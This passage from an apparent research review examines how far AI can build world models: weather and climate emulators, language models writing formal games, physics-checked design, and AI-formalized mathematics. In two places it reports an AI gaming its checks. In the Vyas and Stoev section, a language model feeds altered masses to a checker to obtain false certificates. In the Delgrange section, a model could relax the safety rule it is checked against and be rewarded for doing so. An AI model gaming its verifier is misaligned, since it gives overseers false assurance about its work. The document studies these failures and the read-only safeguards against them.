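*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) also found that learned ensembles forecast record heat better than numerical models, and measurements from weather stations confirmed the result. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical correction to single forecasts from each model and found that GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. These findings are compatible with FourCastNet's failure. A record in one place may resemble weather elsewhere in the training data, whereas Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical storms worldwide from FourCastNet's training data.

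### Warmer seas

Global warming changes conditions everywhere at once, so a model can less often apply what it learned from one region to another. The AIMIP groups also ran their models with the sea surface 2 °C and 4 °C warmer everywhere. Nobody knows exactly how the air would respond, but physics-based models indicate that it should warm about as much as the sea, and more over land.

| Model | Solver for the known equations | Match with observed warming, 2015–2024 | Response to warmer seas |
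|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | Yes | Better | Plausible, with extra warming over land |
| DLESyM | No | Better | Plausible, with extra warming over land |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | No | Better | Warming, but nothing extra over land |
| ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5 | No | Worse | Too little warming over the sea, and cooling over land |

The hybrid did well, but so did DLESyM, which has no solver. A human decision may have helped DLESyM. Sea temperatures don't exist on land, so modellers have to choose what values to give the model there. DLESyM's makers interpolate them from the surrounding seas, so these values rose along with the seas in the test. The makers of ArchesWeather, cBottle and MD-1.5 use values that stay constant. This choice can't be the full explanation, since ACE2.1 treats land much as NeuralGCM does and still cooled over land.

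Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, looked more closely at a different version of NeuralGCM. With seas 4 °C warmer, the air near the surface warmed by about 3.0 °C, compared with 4.2 °C in physics-based models. They suspect that missing feedbacks from the land explain the difference. Rainfall increased by 4.1% per degree of warming, compared with 3.4% in the physics-based models. The southern hemisphere's westerly jet moved towards the equator by 0.64° of latitude per degree of warming, whereas in physics-based models it moves 0.38° towards the pole. This happened even though the equations of motion were correct, because those equations respond to temperature differences that the network had helped to get wrong.

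Earlier versions of the model were less robust. Kochkov and colleagues started 37 simulations of the recent past, and only 22 stayed stable for 40 years. With seas 4 °C warmer, the simulated climate drifted. The published paper, *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*, states in its abstract that the model does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates.

Other hybrids have also worked under the same amount of warming. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025) reports on a network that Han and colleagues trained only on simulations with present-day seas and then ran inside a climate model. The hybrid remained stable for a decade with seas 4 °C warmer and accurately reproduced the changes in circulation and extreme rain, though its accuracy can only be judged against other simulations because nobody has observed such a climate.

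### When the network stands in for a missing cause

Some of NeuralGCM's clearest errors in the warming tests appeared around the bottom of the stratosphere, where the model cooled the tropical air too much. Chen and colleagues trace this to the information available to the network in training. Over recent decades, rising carbon dioxide and falling ozone cooled the lower stratosphere while the seas warmed. NeuralGCM has no input for either gas, so its network probably learned to associate a warm sea with a cold stratosphere. It produced the same cooling in the test, even though only the sea had changed.

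To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere by 1 °C during the training period while the seas warm by 0.5 °C. A network whose only input is sea temperature can fit the record perfectly by learning 2 °C of stratospheric cooling for each degree of sea warming. In a test with seas 4 °C warmer and no change in carbon dioxide, it wrongly predicts 8 °C of cooling.

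Leaving out the gas is a structural error, and the fitted network compensates for it wherever the historical pattern holds, much as β compensated for the missing latent stage in the epidemic example. But β is one number with a known meaning, so an epidemiologist may notice when its value looks implausible. A network has much more room to absorb an error, and no single number in it would look wrong. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator* (2025) explains that NeuralGCM's network learns from the gap between the solver's output and ERA5. The network therefore absorbs anything that contributes to this gap, whether a cloud, a missing gas or a grid that is too coarse.

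Adding carbon dioxide as an input can cause a different problem. It rises so steadily that a model can use it as a clock and memorize when each major El Niño happened, so the AIMIP organizers did not allow it. Without it, ACE2.1 failed to reproduce the warming trend, which a similar version with carbon dioxide had captured. This is one of the better arguments for human-chosen structure, because a physicist could write the effect of carbon dioxide on radiation as an equation and keep the gas out of the network's inputs. Kochkov and colleagues suggest adding physics-based radiation to NeuralGCM, though for other reasons.

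Conservation laws are also hard to guarantee, even with the equations fixed, because the network adds its own changes to those from the solver. None of the three error measures that Kochkov and colleagues use to train the single-forecast version penalizes creating or destroying mass or energy. For long runs, Chen and colleagues hold the global average surface pressure constant, which the model's documentation recommends for stability. Surface pressure is the weight of the air above each square metre, so this fixes the atmosphere's total mass but doesn't correct whatever made it drift. The AIMIP version has a better safeguard for water. It calculates rainfall from each column's water budget and the predicted evaporation, and adjusts the evaporation if rainfall would otherwise be negative. Kochkov and colleagues still list obeying physical constraints among the open problems for learned climate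 models.

The solver does keep forecast winds more consistent with pressure. Away from the tropics, large-scale winds nearly balance the pressure differences that drive them. GraphCast's error in this balance grows as the forecast gets longer, while NeuralGCM's hardly changes after the first few days. ECMWF's pure physics model reproduces the balance slightly more accurately than either.

### What the equations offer a safety case

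None of these models has a formal guarantee. A verifier might be able to prove something about the solver, but the forecast also depends on the network, so a proof about the whole model would need to cover both. Good test scores put no limit on the network's error in a new situation. In the ranking by Dalrymple and colleagues, NeuralGCM combines a part that experts can audit in full, as level 3 requires, with a trained part that nobody can inspect, as at level 1.

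For someone building a world model, the main reason to fix the equations is therefore that it makes the model easier to audit. Fully learned models match the hybrids' average accuracy where data are plentiful, and in the warming tests one of them behaved as plausibly as the hybrid. But NeuralGCM's solver handles all horizontal movement, so a physicist can isolate what the network does to a single column of air, such as how much water it adds or removes. The physicist can also see from the short list of inputs that carbon dioxide is missing. However, the first version of NeuralGCM learned only the difference between rain and evaporation, so nobody could check either one separately.

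Fast simulation also helps experts audit the models. NeuralGCM can simulate 70,000 days of weather in 24 hours on one specialized chip, while a detailed physics model simulates 19 days in the same time on 13,824 processor cores. Experts can run many more tests like the one with warmer seas, but they still have to think of the tests and recognize a wrong answer.

Modellers can also make the fitted part readable. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes a version of the climate model ICON in which machine learning produces an equation for a small-scale process, much as language models can write whole models as code. The model matched observations better once modellers recalibrated the existing formulas together with the new one. The old formulas had presumably been compensating for one another's errors, as a network does.

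A guarantee for a hybrid model would probably need bounds that contain every possible effect of clouds, rain and radiation. Past weather can help physicists choose those bounds, but they would have to justify them for climates that nobody has observed.

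## Language models that choose the structure themselves

The weather and climate modellers left nearly all the fitting to machines, but they still chose the variables, the grid and the inputs. A language model can make choices like these too. It can take a paragraph of ordinary prose, choose who and what to include in a model, which actions are possible and what they lead to, and write the model as code. If it did this well, the experts would have little left to do except read the result.

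Djaffal and colleagues tested this in November 2026. They gave five language models written descriptions of situations and asked for a formal world model of each.

### From a paragraph to a game

The world models had to take the form of *partially observable stochastic games*. A stochastic game lists some players, the states that the world can be in, and the actions open to each player. In each state the players choose their actions, and the combination a determines how likely each next state s′ is:

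P(s′ | s, a)

In a "partially observable" game, players might not see the whole state, so the game's definition also has to specify what each player observes after every move.

In one scenario, a hospitality robot arranges the seating for a corporate dinner in Riyadh. The host wants men and women at the same tables, but a staff member privately tells the robot that the venue prefers to separate them. A formal version might have the robot, the host and the staff member as players, "host and venue disagree" as a state, and "ask the host again" as an action. The writer also has to decide whether the guests are players, whether the robot can refuse, and whether a complaint afterwards is a possible ending. The description doesn't determine these choices, so the writer is choosing an abstraction.

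The benchmark has 44 scenarios. Ten are toy environments for testing the scoring method, nine are games with known rules, eleven are open-ended situations with competing interests, and fourteen depend on cultural norms. Djaffal and colleagues analysed 410 outputs, with 135 from the games (five language models, nine games, three attempts each), 135 from the open-ended situations and 140 from the cultural scenarios.

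Of the 135 game models, 134 were mechanically valid, meaning that the code ran, the probabilities added up to one and every action led to a state that existed. Djaffal and colleagues then compared each model with a reference they had written by hand for the same game. They first matched up players, states and actions, so that different names or a different order didn't count as errors, and then followed both models for up to three moves from the start.

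The comparison yields two numbers. *Coverage* is the share of the reference's structure that the generated model reproduces, and *precision* is the share of the generated model's structure that the reference contains. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)

Suppose a reference has 10 transitions, and a language model writes 40, including 8 of those 10. Coverage is 0.8, precision is 0.2, and F1 is 0.32. A language model can therefore include most of the reference transitions and still have a low F1 because it adds many others.

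Only 28 of the 134 valid models matched their reference exactly. The mean F1 was 0.366, and half of the models scored below 0.18.

| Language model | Coverage | Precision | F1 | Exact matches out of 27 | F1 on a more lenient measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 6 | 0.82 |
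| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.52 |

The ranking has little to do with a model's ability to write correct code. Claude Opus 5 came last, even though it is one of the most capable models in the group and all 27 of its games ran. It lost points mostly by writing richer games than the reference called for. Llama 3.3, a much older model, had the most exact matches.

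### Four bids instead of two

The clearest case is the benchmark's G6, a bidding game. In the reference game, players can make one of two bids, and the scoring rubric explicitly rules out invented bid amounts. In one attempt, Opus 5 gave the players four possible bids (0, 1, 2 and 3). Its game had 101 states and an F1 of 0.038.

Djaffal and colleagues report that 4 of the 101 states are "type" states and 16 are ties. These numbers fit an auction with two bidders, each of whom privately has one of two valuations and chooses one of four bids. The valuations can combine in 4 ways, and each combination allows 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of bids, of which 4 are ties. That gives 16 ties and 48 decided auctions. If a coin toss settles each tie, there are another 32 endings. With the starting state, the total is 1 + 4 + 16 + 48 + 32 = 101. The same design with two possible bids per bidder would need only 37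 states.

This reading produces a different auction from the intended one, though it is a sensible auction and a line-by-line check would find no mistake in it. The extra bids change which strategies the players can use to coordinate, and a plan that relies on bidding 3 is impossible in the intended game. A verifier can't detect the error, for the same reason that a proof assistant accepts a mistranslated theorem.

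In the open-ended situations, four of the five language models made the opposite mistake. They left out much of the expected structure, covering 21% to 38% of it, though most of what they did include was justified. Opus 5 was again the exception and covered 72%. In a comparison of one valid game per situation, every game by Opus 5 gave at least one player a choice between actions, but only 1 of 11 by GPT-5.6 Sol did. The other ten contain no decisions, so they cannot be used to study whether an AI's decision could do irreversible harm.

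In the cultural scenarios, Djaffal and colleagues changed only the country. One scenario concerns an anonymous complaint, without evidence, about a manager. When the location was India, Llama 3.3 wrote a game with 8 states in which two steps lead from examining the evidence to taking action. When the location was "USA (Native American)", it wrote a game with 16 states and a much longer procedure. Some of the differences between countries could be due to chance, even though this one looks like bias. Each combination of model, scenario and location was sampled only once. In the games, where the prompt stayed identical and the randomness setting was at its lowest, only 4 of the 45 pairs of model and game matched the reference in all three attempts.

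### How bad are these scores really?

The F1 of 0.366 somewhat overstates the problem, because F1 penalizes a model for splitting one state into two, which is often harmless and sometimes an improvement. The handwritten models of the toy environments passed every other test, but one scored only 0.68 because it divided events more finely than its reference did.

The scores also depend heavily on the measure. When Djaffal and colleagues scored the same games with a more lenient method that compares lists of features, the averages rose to between 0.52 and 0.82. The game G9 has one of the lowest scores on the strict measure, 0.127, but averages about 0.82 on the lenient one. Opus 5 averages only 0.11 on the bidding game even with the lenient method, so its invented bids are a real departure rather than a side effect of the scoring.

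Djaffal and colleagues also switched off the language models' reasoning in the game track, which put the models at a disadvantage. Nine games are a small sample, and nobody has measured whether the differences would lead a planner to worse decisions. The semantic checks, which are supposed to test meaning instead of structure, were automatic and passed all 135 games, including the one with four bids. Djaffal and colleagues have designed a procedure in which people would label what each model must include and must leave out, but they haven't run it.

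The study most needs a human baseline. Two game theorists who formalized the same description independently would probably not match exactly either, and nobody knows whether their F1 would be 0.9 or 0.4. Scores varied more between games than between language models, which Djaffal and colleagues take as a sign that some descriptions allow several reasonable formalizations. If so, a low score partly reflects how much the description left open, and not only the AI's mistakes. Somebody still has to decide which reading is right.

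### When the structure is fixed

Vyas and Stoev (2026), in *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*, did not let the language model choose any of the structure. A person states a design goal, such as an electrical filter with a given cutoff frequency. The language model proposes a design, and a physics engine, ordinary code that implements published equations, calculates whether the design meets the goal. If it doesn't, the engine returns the violated law and the size of the violation, and the language model tries again. A run can end with a certified design, a verdict that the goal is impossible, or "unknown".

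Their tests covered drones, DNA, gravitational waves, electronics and drug particles, with ten achievable goals and five impossible ones in each field. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced valid designs for 26 of the 50 achievable goals without the engine, and got designs certified for 44 with it.

Adding a checker was not enough to make the certificates trustworthy, however. One impossible goal describes two black holes of 36 and 29 solar masses and asks for confirmation that their "chirp mass", a quantity that governs their gravitational-wave signal, is 50. The formula is

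M = (m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5),

which gives 28.1. In one version of the system, the language model passed the masses to the checker itself. It could then submit a different pair, for example two black holes of 57.4 solar masses, for which 50 is correct. The checker would certify a true statement about the wrong black holes. On three goals of this kind, Gemini obtained a false certificate in 10 of 15 attempts.

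Vyas and Stoev fixed this by making every quantity that the goal specifies read-only. The language model can write only the free design variables, and the engine calculates the quantity under test. The system produced no false certificates in 80 trials with impossible goals, even when Vyas and Stoev put a known bug back into the engine. That result alone is still compatible with a failure rate of more than 3%. The design gives a stronger reason for confidence, because the language model cannot enter the number it would need to falsify.

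This result supports the premise that a limited AI can do the labour. Llama 3.3 70B got only 33 of the 50 achievable goals certified, against Gemini's 44, but it obtained no false certificates either. When it failed, it had usually read the engine's correction and repeated the right value in a sentence, but never submitted it. Using a weaker AI therefore lost some useful designs but did not make the certified ones less safe. Only these two models worked under the read-only rules. A third, Llama 3.1 8B, ran only with the vulnerable checker and reached no verdict on any of 25 impossible goals. It therefore produced no false certificates, but this mainly shows that an assistant can be too weak to be useful.

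It is unclear how far this carries over to world models, because people had already done all of the experts' part of the work. They had chosen the equations, written them into the engine and decided which quantities the goal fixes. A drug particle that satisfies the engine's equations may still clump in the laboratory, because those equations leave out the forces from layers of water around the particle. No restriction on the language model would reveal this structural error. Vyas and Stoev also found that a simple solver without any language model could handle all 14 of the filter and chirp-mass targets they tried. In such cases the language model makes the problem easier to state.

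A more basic difference is that an AI writing the world model can change any part of it. Swapping the masses and inventing the bids are much the same mistake, but only in the physics experiment had somebody locked the values that mattered. In the bidding game, an expert could likewise enter the players and the two permitted bids as read-only and let the AI write the rest. This would have prevented the invented bids, but it would not have helped with a missing player, since an expert can't lock something that nobody has thought of.

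### Declared rules, generated code

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) describes a division of work close to that remedy. A person specifies the contents of the state, the possible actions, the rules in plain language, and some *invariants*, conditions that must always hold. A language model then writes the program that turns one state into the next. The system accepts the program if it has the right form and satisfies the invariants in a series of trial runs. A second language model can also check the program against the rules.

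Once accepted, the program is fixed, and its errors don't build up as they do when a model predicts each step separately. On three small test worlds, including a queue of patients and a software team's backlog, generated programs exactly reproduced all 24 runs of 20 steps. A language model that directly predicted each next state completed none of them. In the backlog example, it made its first error after 2.3 steps on average.

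These numbers are impressive for formalization, but they don't show that the AI can choose an abstraction, because people had declared the abstraction in advance. Schwoebel and colleagues also report that the checks accepted every program written by a small language model with 3 billion parameters, although none was correct in all its branches. In the epidemic example, natural invariants would be that S, I and R add up to 1 and that none of them is negative. A program with an infectious period of 7 days instead of 10 satisfies both.

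In the physics experiment, a weaker AI is less useful but no less safe, because the physics engine calculates the property people want to know. That pattern does not hold here, because an invariant rules out only some errors and a weak AI can still make others. Whether a limited AI is safe depends on which kind of check the experts can build, and for the faithfulness of a world model they usually have only partial checks like invariants.

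### Letting the data judge

If nobody can check a structure directly, it is sometimes possible to use data to choose between the candidates. Statisticians have long worked in a cycle called Box's loop, in which they propose a model, fit it, look for mismatches with the data, and revise it. *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (2024) describes a system in which a language model takes the statistician's role. It writes the statistical model as a probabilistic program, standard software fits the program, and the language model criticizes the fit and proposes a better version. Probabilistic programs work well here because language models write code reliably and the same software can fit very different structures.

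People still choose the data. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) reproduces the prompt for a version of this loop, and the prompt begins with a description of the dataset and its columns. A language model can propose any relationship between the columns and add hidden variables, but it gets no evidence about anything nobody recorded. NeuralGCM's network had the same problem with carbon dioxide.

Criticizing the fit also cannot distinguish structures that fit equally well, such as the SIR and SEIR models early in an epidemic, which takes a new kind of measurement. In the older version of the loop, a language model also chose the next experiment. *Model Discovery Agent* combines the language model with Bayesian experiment design, which favours measurements for which the candidate models predict different results.

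Contact tracing would be such a measurement for the new disease. Suppose health workers follow newly infected people and record when those people infect others. In the SIR model with an average infectious period of 10 days, about 39% of these infections happen within five days of the person's own infection. In the SEIR model, which adds a latent stage of 5 days on average, only about 15% do. If 3 of 20 traced infections happened within five days, that result is about 17 times as probable under SEIR as under SIR. Someone who started with odds of 8 to 1 against the more complicated SEIR model, as in the example of Bengio's proposal, would now favour it by about 2 to 1.

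An AI could plan and calculate all of this, and would probably also think of the latent stage, since textbooks cover it. So there is a good case for letting the AI choose the structure when somebody has already thought about the question and it can be settled with data that is practical to collect. The case is weaker when the deciding data could only come from a disaster, or would come too late to help.

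*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) goes further and proposes that language models choose the structure while an AI system is operating. The paper is a research agenda and has no results. When an agent meets something new, a language model would propose a specification and write a program to serve as the world model. A verifier would check the two against each other and return counterexamples, and the language model would revise its work. Delgrange's running example is a delivery agent in a warehouse. If a corridor is blocked, the language model would update the specification and the world model, and the agent would find another route.

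The language model writes both the plan and the rules the plan is checked against. If the delivery can't satisfy the rule about keeping clear of workers, the model can remove the counterexample by relaxing the rule instead of finding a better route. Delgrange also suggests using the verifier's verdict as a reward in training, which would reinforce whichever of these two fixes is easier to learn. Making the list of rules read-only, like the masses, would prevent the worst of this.

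Another part of the agenda deals with missing structure more directly. The agent would keep track of how well its experience supports each part of its model. In the example, the agent finds a shortcut that forklifts use. It has rarely visited the shortcut, but its model predicts that the route is safe. The verifier would mark the route as uncertified because there is too little data about it. People wouldn't learn from this that forklifts exist, but they would know to investigate the shortcut.

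### Research taste

Choosing an abstraction takes judgement, as research does. Several groups have tried to measure how good AI's research judgement is, often calling it "research taste", and their results are mixed.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) report the most favourable result, in *TasteVal*. They set eight open-ended problems from AI research, such as choosing training data or modelling human preferences. The AI under test only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, ran the experiments. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, who worked under the same conditions and without AI help. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one specialized chip.

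The multiplier compares the computing time that the best expert attempt and an AI need to reach the same score. If the expert attempt needs 40 hours and the AI needs 20, the AI's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, about one-thirtieth of what the experts cost. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled roughly every three months.

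This is close to the work in Box's loop, and it suggests that AI can now revise a structure in response to results at least as efficiently as good researchers can. But in these problems the AI could check a clear score after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score in a variant of four problems, the multiplier of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems the drop is not statistically significant, and it may overstate the loss, since the experts in the comparison had seen the score. Still, the variant is more like world modelling, because nobody can look up the faithfulness of a world model after each revision.

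Jaffe and Sherburn also noticed that the strongest human attempts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. A modeller who doesn't measure it is liable to add structure that explains only noise.

None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, and most of the better ones combined known methods. None of the human submissions contained a new component either, and 72% combined known ones. The lack of new components may not matter much for world models, at least in the fields that ARIA originally wanted, where the science is "known in principle". For example, adding a latent stage to an SIR model requires no invention.

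TasteVal gave everybody the problem to solve, so it didn't measure how well they choose problems. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer to measuring this in *TASTE*. They asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, then tested whether language models preferred the same proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. The intervals for the models are about 10 percentage points either way, so most of the models are hard to tell apart from chance.

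Language models' progress at choosing structure doesn't seem to follow their progress on other tasks. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score near chance, although Baig and colleagues count them among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If those are part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the remaining 18 right. Baig and colleagues have some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal fits the question when both proposals address the same one. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but an expert picking one of several world models for the same grid also has to choose between proposals that address the same question.

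There is some reason to doubt the human figure too. Before the researchers discussed the proposals with each other, their preferences agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than by chance. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised agreement to 68%, and keeping only pairs with a clear difference in scores raised it to 77%. The models judged without any such discussion. Experts who choose abstractions may disagree just as often at first, in which case a reliable choice requires several experts, a meeting, and several times the working hours of a single expert.

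Two smaller pieces of evidence from November 2026 fit the same pattern. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had language models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature up to 2025 and compared them with research published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions of that research but did much worse on the concrete approaches. However, this comparison measures how well an AI predicts what researchers will do, so a good idea that nobody pursued in 2026 would count against it.

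### What is left for the expert

AI is already good at improving a model's structure when there is a reliable way to score the result. It is much less dependable when somebody has to judge what the model is for and what it must include. No study so far has compared experts alone, AI alone, and experts with AI on the same world model. Jaffe and Sherburn's experts were not allowed to use AI for the judgements being tested, and Djaffal and colleagues had no human modellers for comparison.

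A promising approach is to have several AIs each choose a structure and have experts examine the differences. For the open-ended situations, Djaffal and colleagues compared the language models' games with each other as well as with the expected features. The games' average agreement with each other was 0.67 for one situation and only 0.15 for another. An expert could skim the first and spend an hour on the second, where the description evidently leaves something important unspecified.

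But models can also agree because they omit the same thing. Four of the five language models left out most of the expected structure in these situations, and when all of them share an omission, the expert sees no difference between their games. The same problem arises when two epidemiologists share a blind spot. It would help if the expert wrote down the essential players and outcomes before seeing any of the games.

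The original plan's safety argument relied on an assistant too limited to be dangerous, but almost all the evidence that AI can choose structure well comes from the most capable models available. A programme that relies on Opus 5.5's judgement about experiments also has to accept whatever else a model that capable can do. A weaker assistant can still provide reliable certificates, as Vyas and Stoev showed, provided that people supply the structure.

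## Formalized mathematics

Mathematicians have gone further than anyone else in leaving the formal work to machines. They choose the definitions and state the theorems, and AI increasingly finds the proofs and writes them in formal language. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17.4 million lines of code, and a public check confirmed it within a day. Mathematics suits this division of labour because a machine can check a proof completely, so it gives a good idea of what is left for people once the machine's part is fast and reliable.

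### What a proof assistant guarantees

Most current projects use the proof assistant Lean together with Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that human experts have checked. A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. A small program called the *kernel* tests whether every step of the proof follows from the axioms and the rules of logic, and it applies the same test to proofs written by mathematicians and by language models. Authors can mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", and anyone can later list the gaps and axioms that a theorem depends on.

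A kernel can have bugs, and Lean's developers had to fix one in 2026. People can guard against this by running a proof through several independently written kernels. But no kernel can test whether the statement says what its author meant. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives a short example in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c if n is at least 3. One might write this in Lean as

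∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

The line compiles and looks right, but the statement is false because ℕ in Lean includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake quickly, since nobody could prove the theorem, but a mistake that leaves the statement provable can go unnoticed for much longer.

### From nineteen months to one day

In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to verify a central theorem of condensed mathematics, a new field, because he was unsure of it himself. The community finished the project, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in July 2022, as Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a history of how mathematicians come to accept proofs.

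Terence Tao and collaborators formalized the proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets that are nearly closed under addition, much more quickly. They began in November 2023, days after the proof appeared, and finished on 5 December. They worked from a *blueprint*, a document that splits a proof into small lemmas and shows how they depend on each other. A contributor can prove one lemma without understanding the whole proof. So mathematicians had already separated choosing the statements from proving them before AI took over much of the proving.

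In September 2025 the startup Math Inc. announced that its AI system Gauss had formalized a strong form of the prime number theorem in three weeks, in about 25,000 lines of Lean. In May 2026 Meta claimed in a paper to have formalized 26 textbooks, but the result was "riddled with errors", according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly report on mathematics and AI. Buzzard had started formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024, with funding for five years. In September 2026 Claude formalized it in 11 days, in about 13 million lines, and by November Anthropic's researchers could do it in 30 hours.

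Compiling so much code takes some effort, but buying a more powerful computer solves the problem. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores.

Another startup, Axiom Math, formalized the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof is tens of thousands of pages long, and no human had fully understood it. Quanta Magazine reports that Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

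OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October 2026 and formalized it in Lean the next day. The conjecture dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (DoNews, 2026) explains that the result also settles two other famous problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. OpenAI published the proof a week later and assigned a group of outside experts to verify it, explain it accessibly, and check which earlier work it drew on.

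### What people still have to read

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how quickly the human part can go when somebody has done it in advance. Levent Alpöge released the proof on 20 November with a four-page note in which he wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it. Dozens of people rebuilt the 175,187 files on their own machines. On 21 November, two organizations that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof, though nobody had yet written the argument out for human readers.

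They could certify it so quickly because Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had written and examined years earlier. To establish what Alpöge's theorem meant, they only had to check that it was exactly that statement, which two comparison tools confirmed.

The earlier examination had been worthwhile. The Riemann hypothesis says where the zeta function can equal zero. The function is undefined at s = 1, but every function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib's definition produces one there too, though nobody chose it on purpose. An early version of the formal statement did not exclude this point. Fukui describes how mathematicians noticed that if the value happened to be 0, the formal hypothesis would be false for a reason unrelated to the real problem. Two other mathematicians then proved that the value is about −0.98, and the current version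 excludes the point.

Where Mathlib lacks the definitions, there is much more to read. In Axiom's classification of finite simple groups, the file with the final statement draws on over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions that fix what the theorem means. Someone reading 50 lines an hour, for example, would need 112 hours to get through them, nearly four times as long as AI now needs for all of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. A proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture for Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public collection of open problems, needs over 10,000 lines of new code before anyone can start on a proof.

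Software can reduce how much experts have to read. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that finds everything a theorem's statement and proof depend on, then removes whatever affects only the proof. For the main theorem of a project on Brownian motion, the tool cut the list from 227 items to 14. This saves experts a great deal of time, and a machine can do it reliably because it only has to trace which definitions the statement uses.

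The phrase "checked in Lean" may also refer to something less than a paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with a Lean theorem. Buzzard reports in the Xena Project post that for around 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the Lean theorems were always the main results, but a reader has to open the file to see which result was checked.

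Formalization can also save readers' time. In 2026, Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a 60-page paper to a number theory journal. The paper claimed that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer thought an error was very likely, declined to look for it and suggested formalizing the argument with AI. Fukui had never written Lean, so AI agents wrote most of the code. After some months, Lean had verified that the theorem follows from one remaining claim, which Fukui could see the paper had never proved. The paper had shown that certain polynomials are not squares of other polynomials and had assumed that their values therefore could never be square numbers. But t² + 1, which is not the square of a polynomial, equals 1 at t = 0, and 1 is a square number. Anyone who wants to continue the work can now start from the unproved claim instead of reading the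 paper from the beginning.

### Yang–Mills theory and its five readers

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have calculated with it for decades, but nobody had shown that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. There is a million-dollar Millennium Prize for proving this and also proving that the theory has a *mass gap*, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the first part and formalized the proof in Lean. The version in ordinary mathematical language is 1,147 pages long, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026).

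OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross. The committee was well placed to judge the statement because one member, Arthur Jaffe, had written the problem's official description, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, with Edward Witten. The committee's reports appeared as a series of short statements, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026).

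On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues said they were comparing the definitions and problem statement in the Lean files with those that physicists and mathematicians normally use, and the formal proof with the informal one. They hoped to finish very soon. By 25 November, 30 days after OpenAI's announcement, they had finished and reported on the check. The 30 days are elapsed time rather than hours of work, but that is still about 30 times as long as the Riemann hypothesis took, even though a computer had already verified this proof.

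They found that OpenAI's formal theorem was initially "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed is Yang–Mills theory. They then wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them, so the weakness was in the theorem's statement rather than in the construction.

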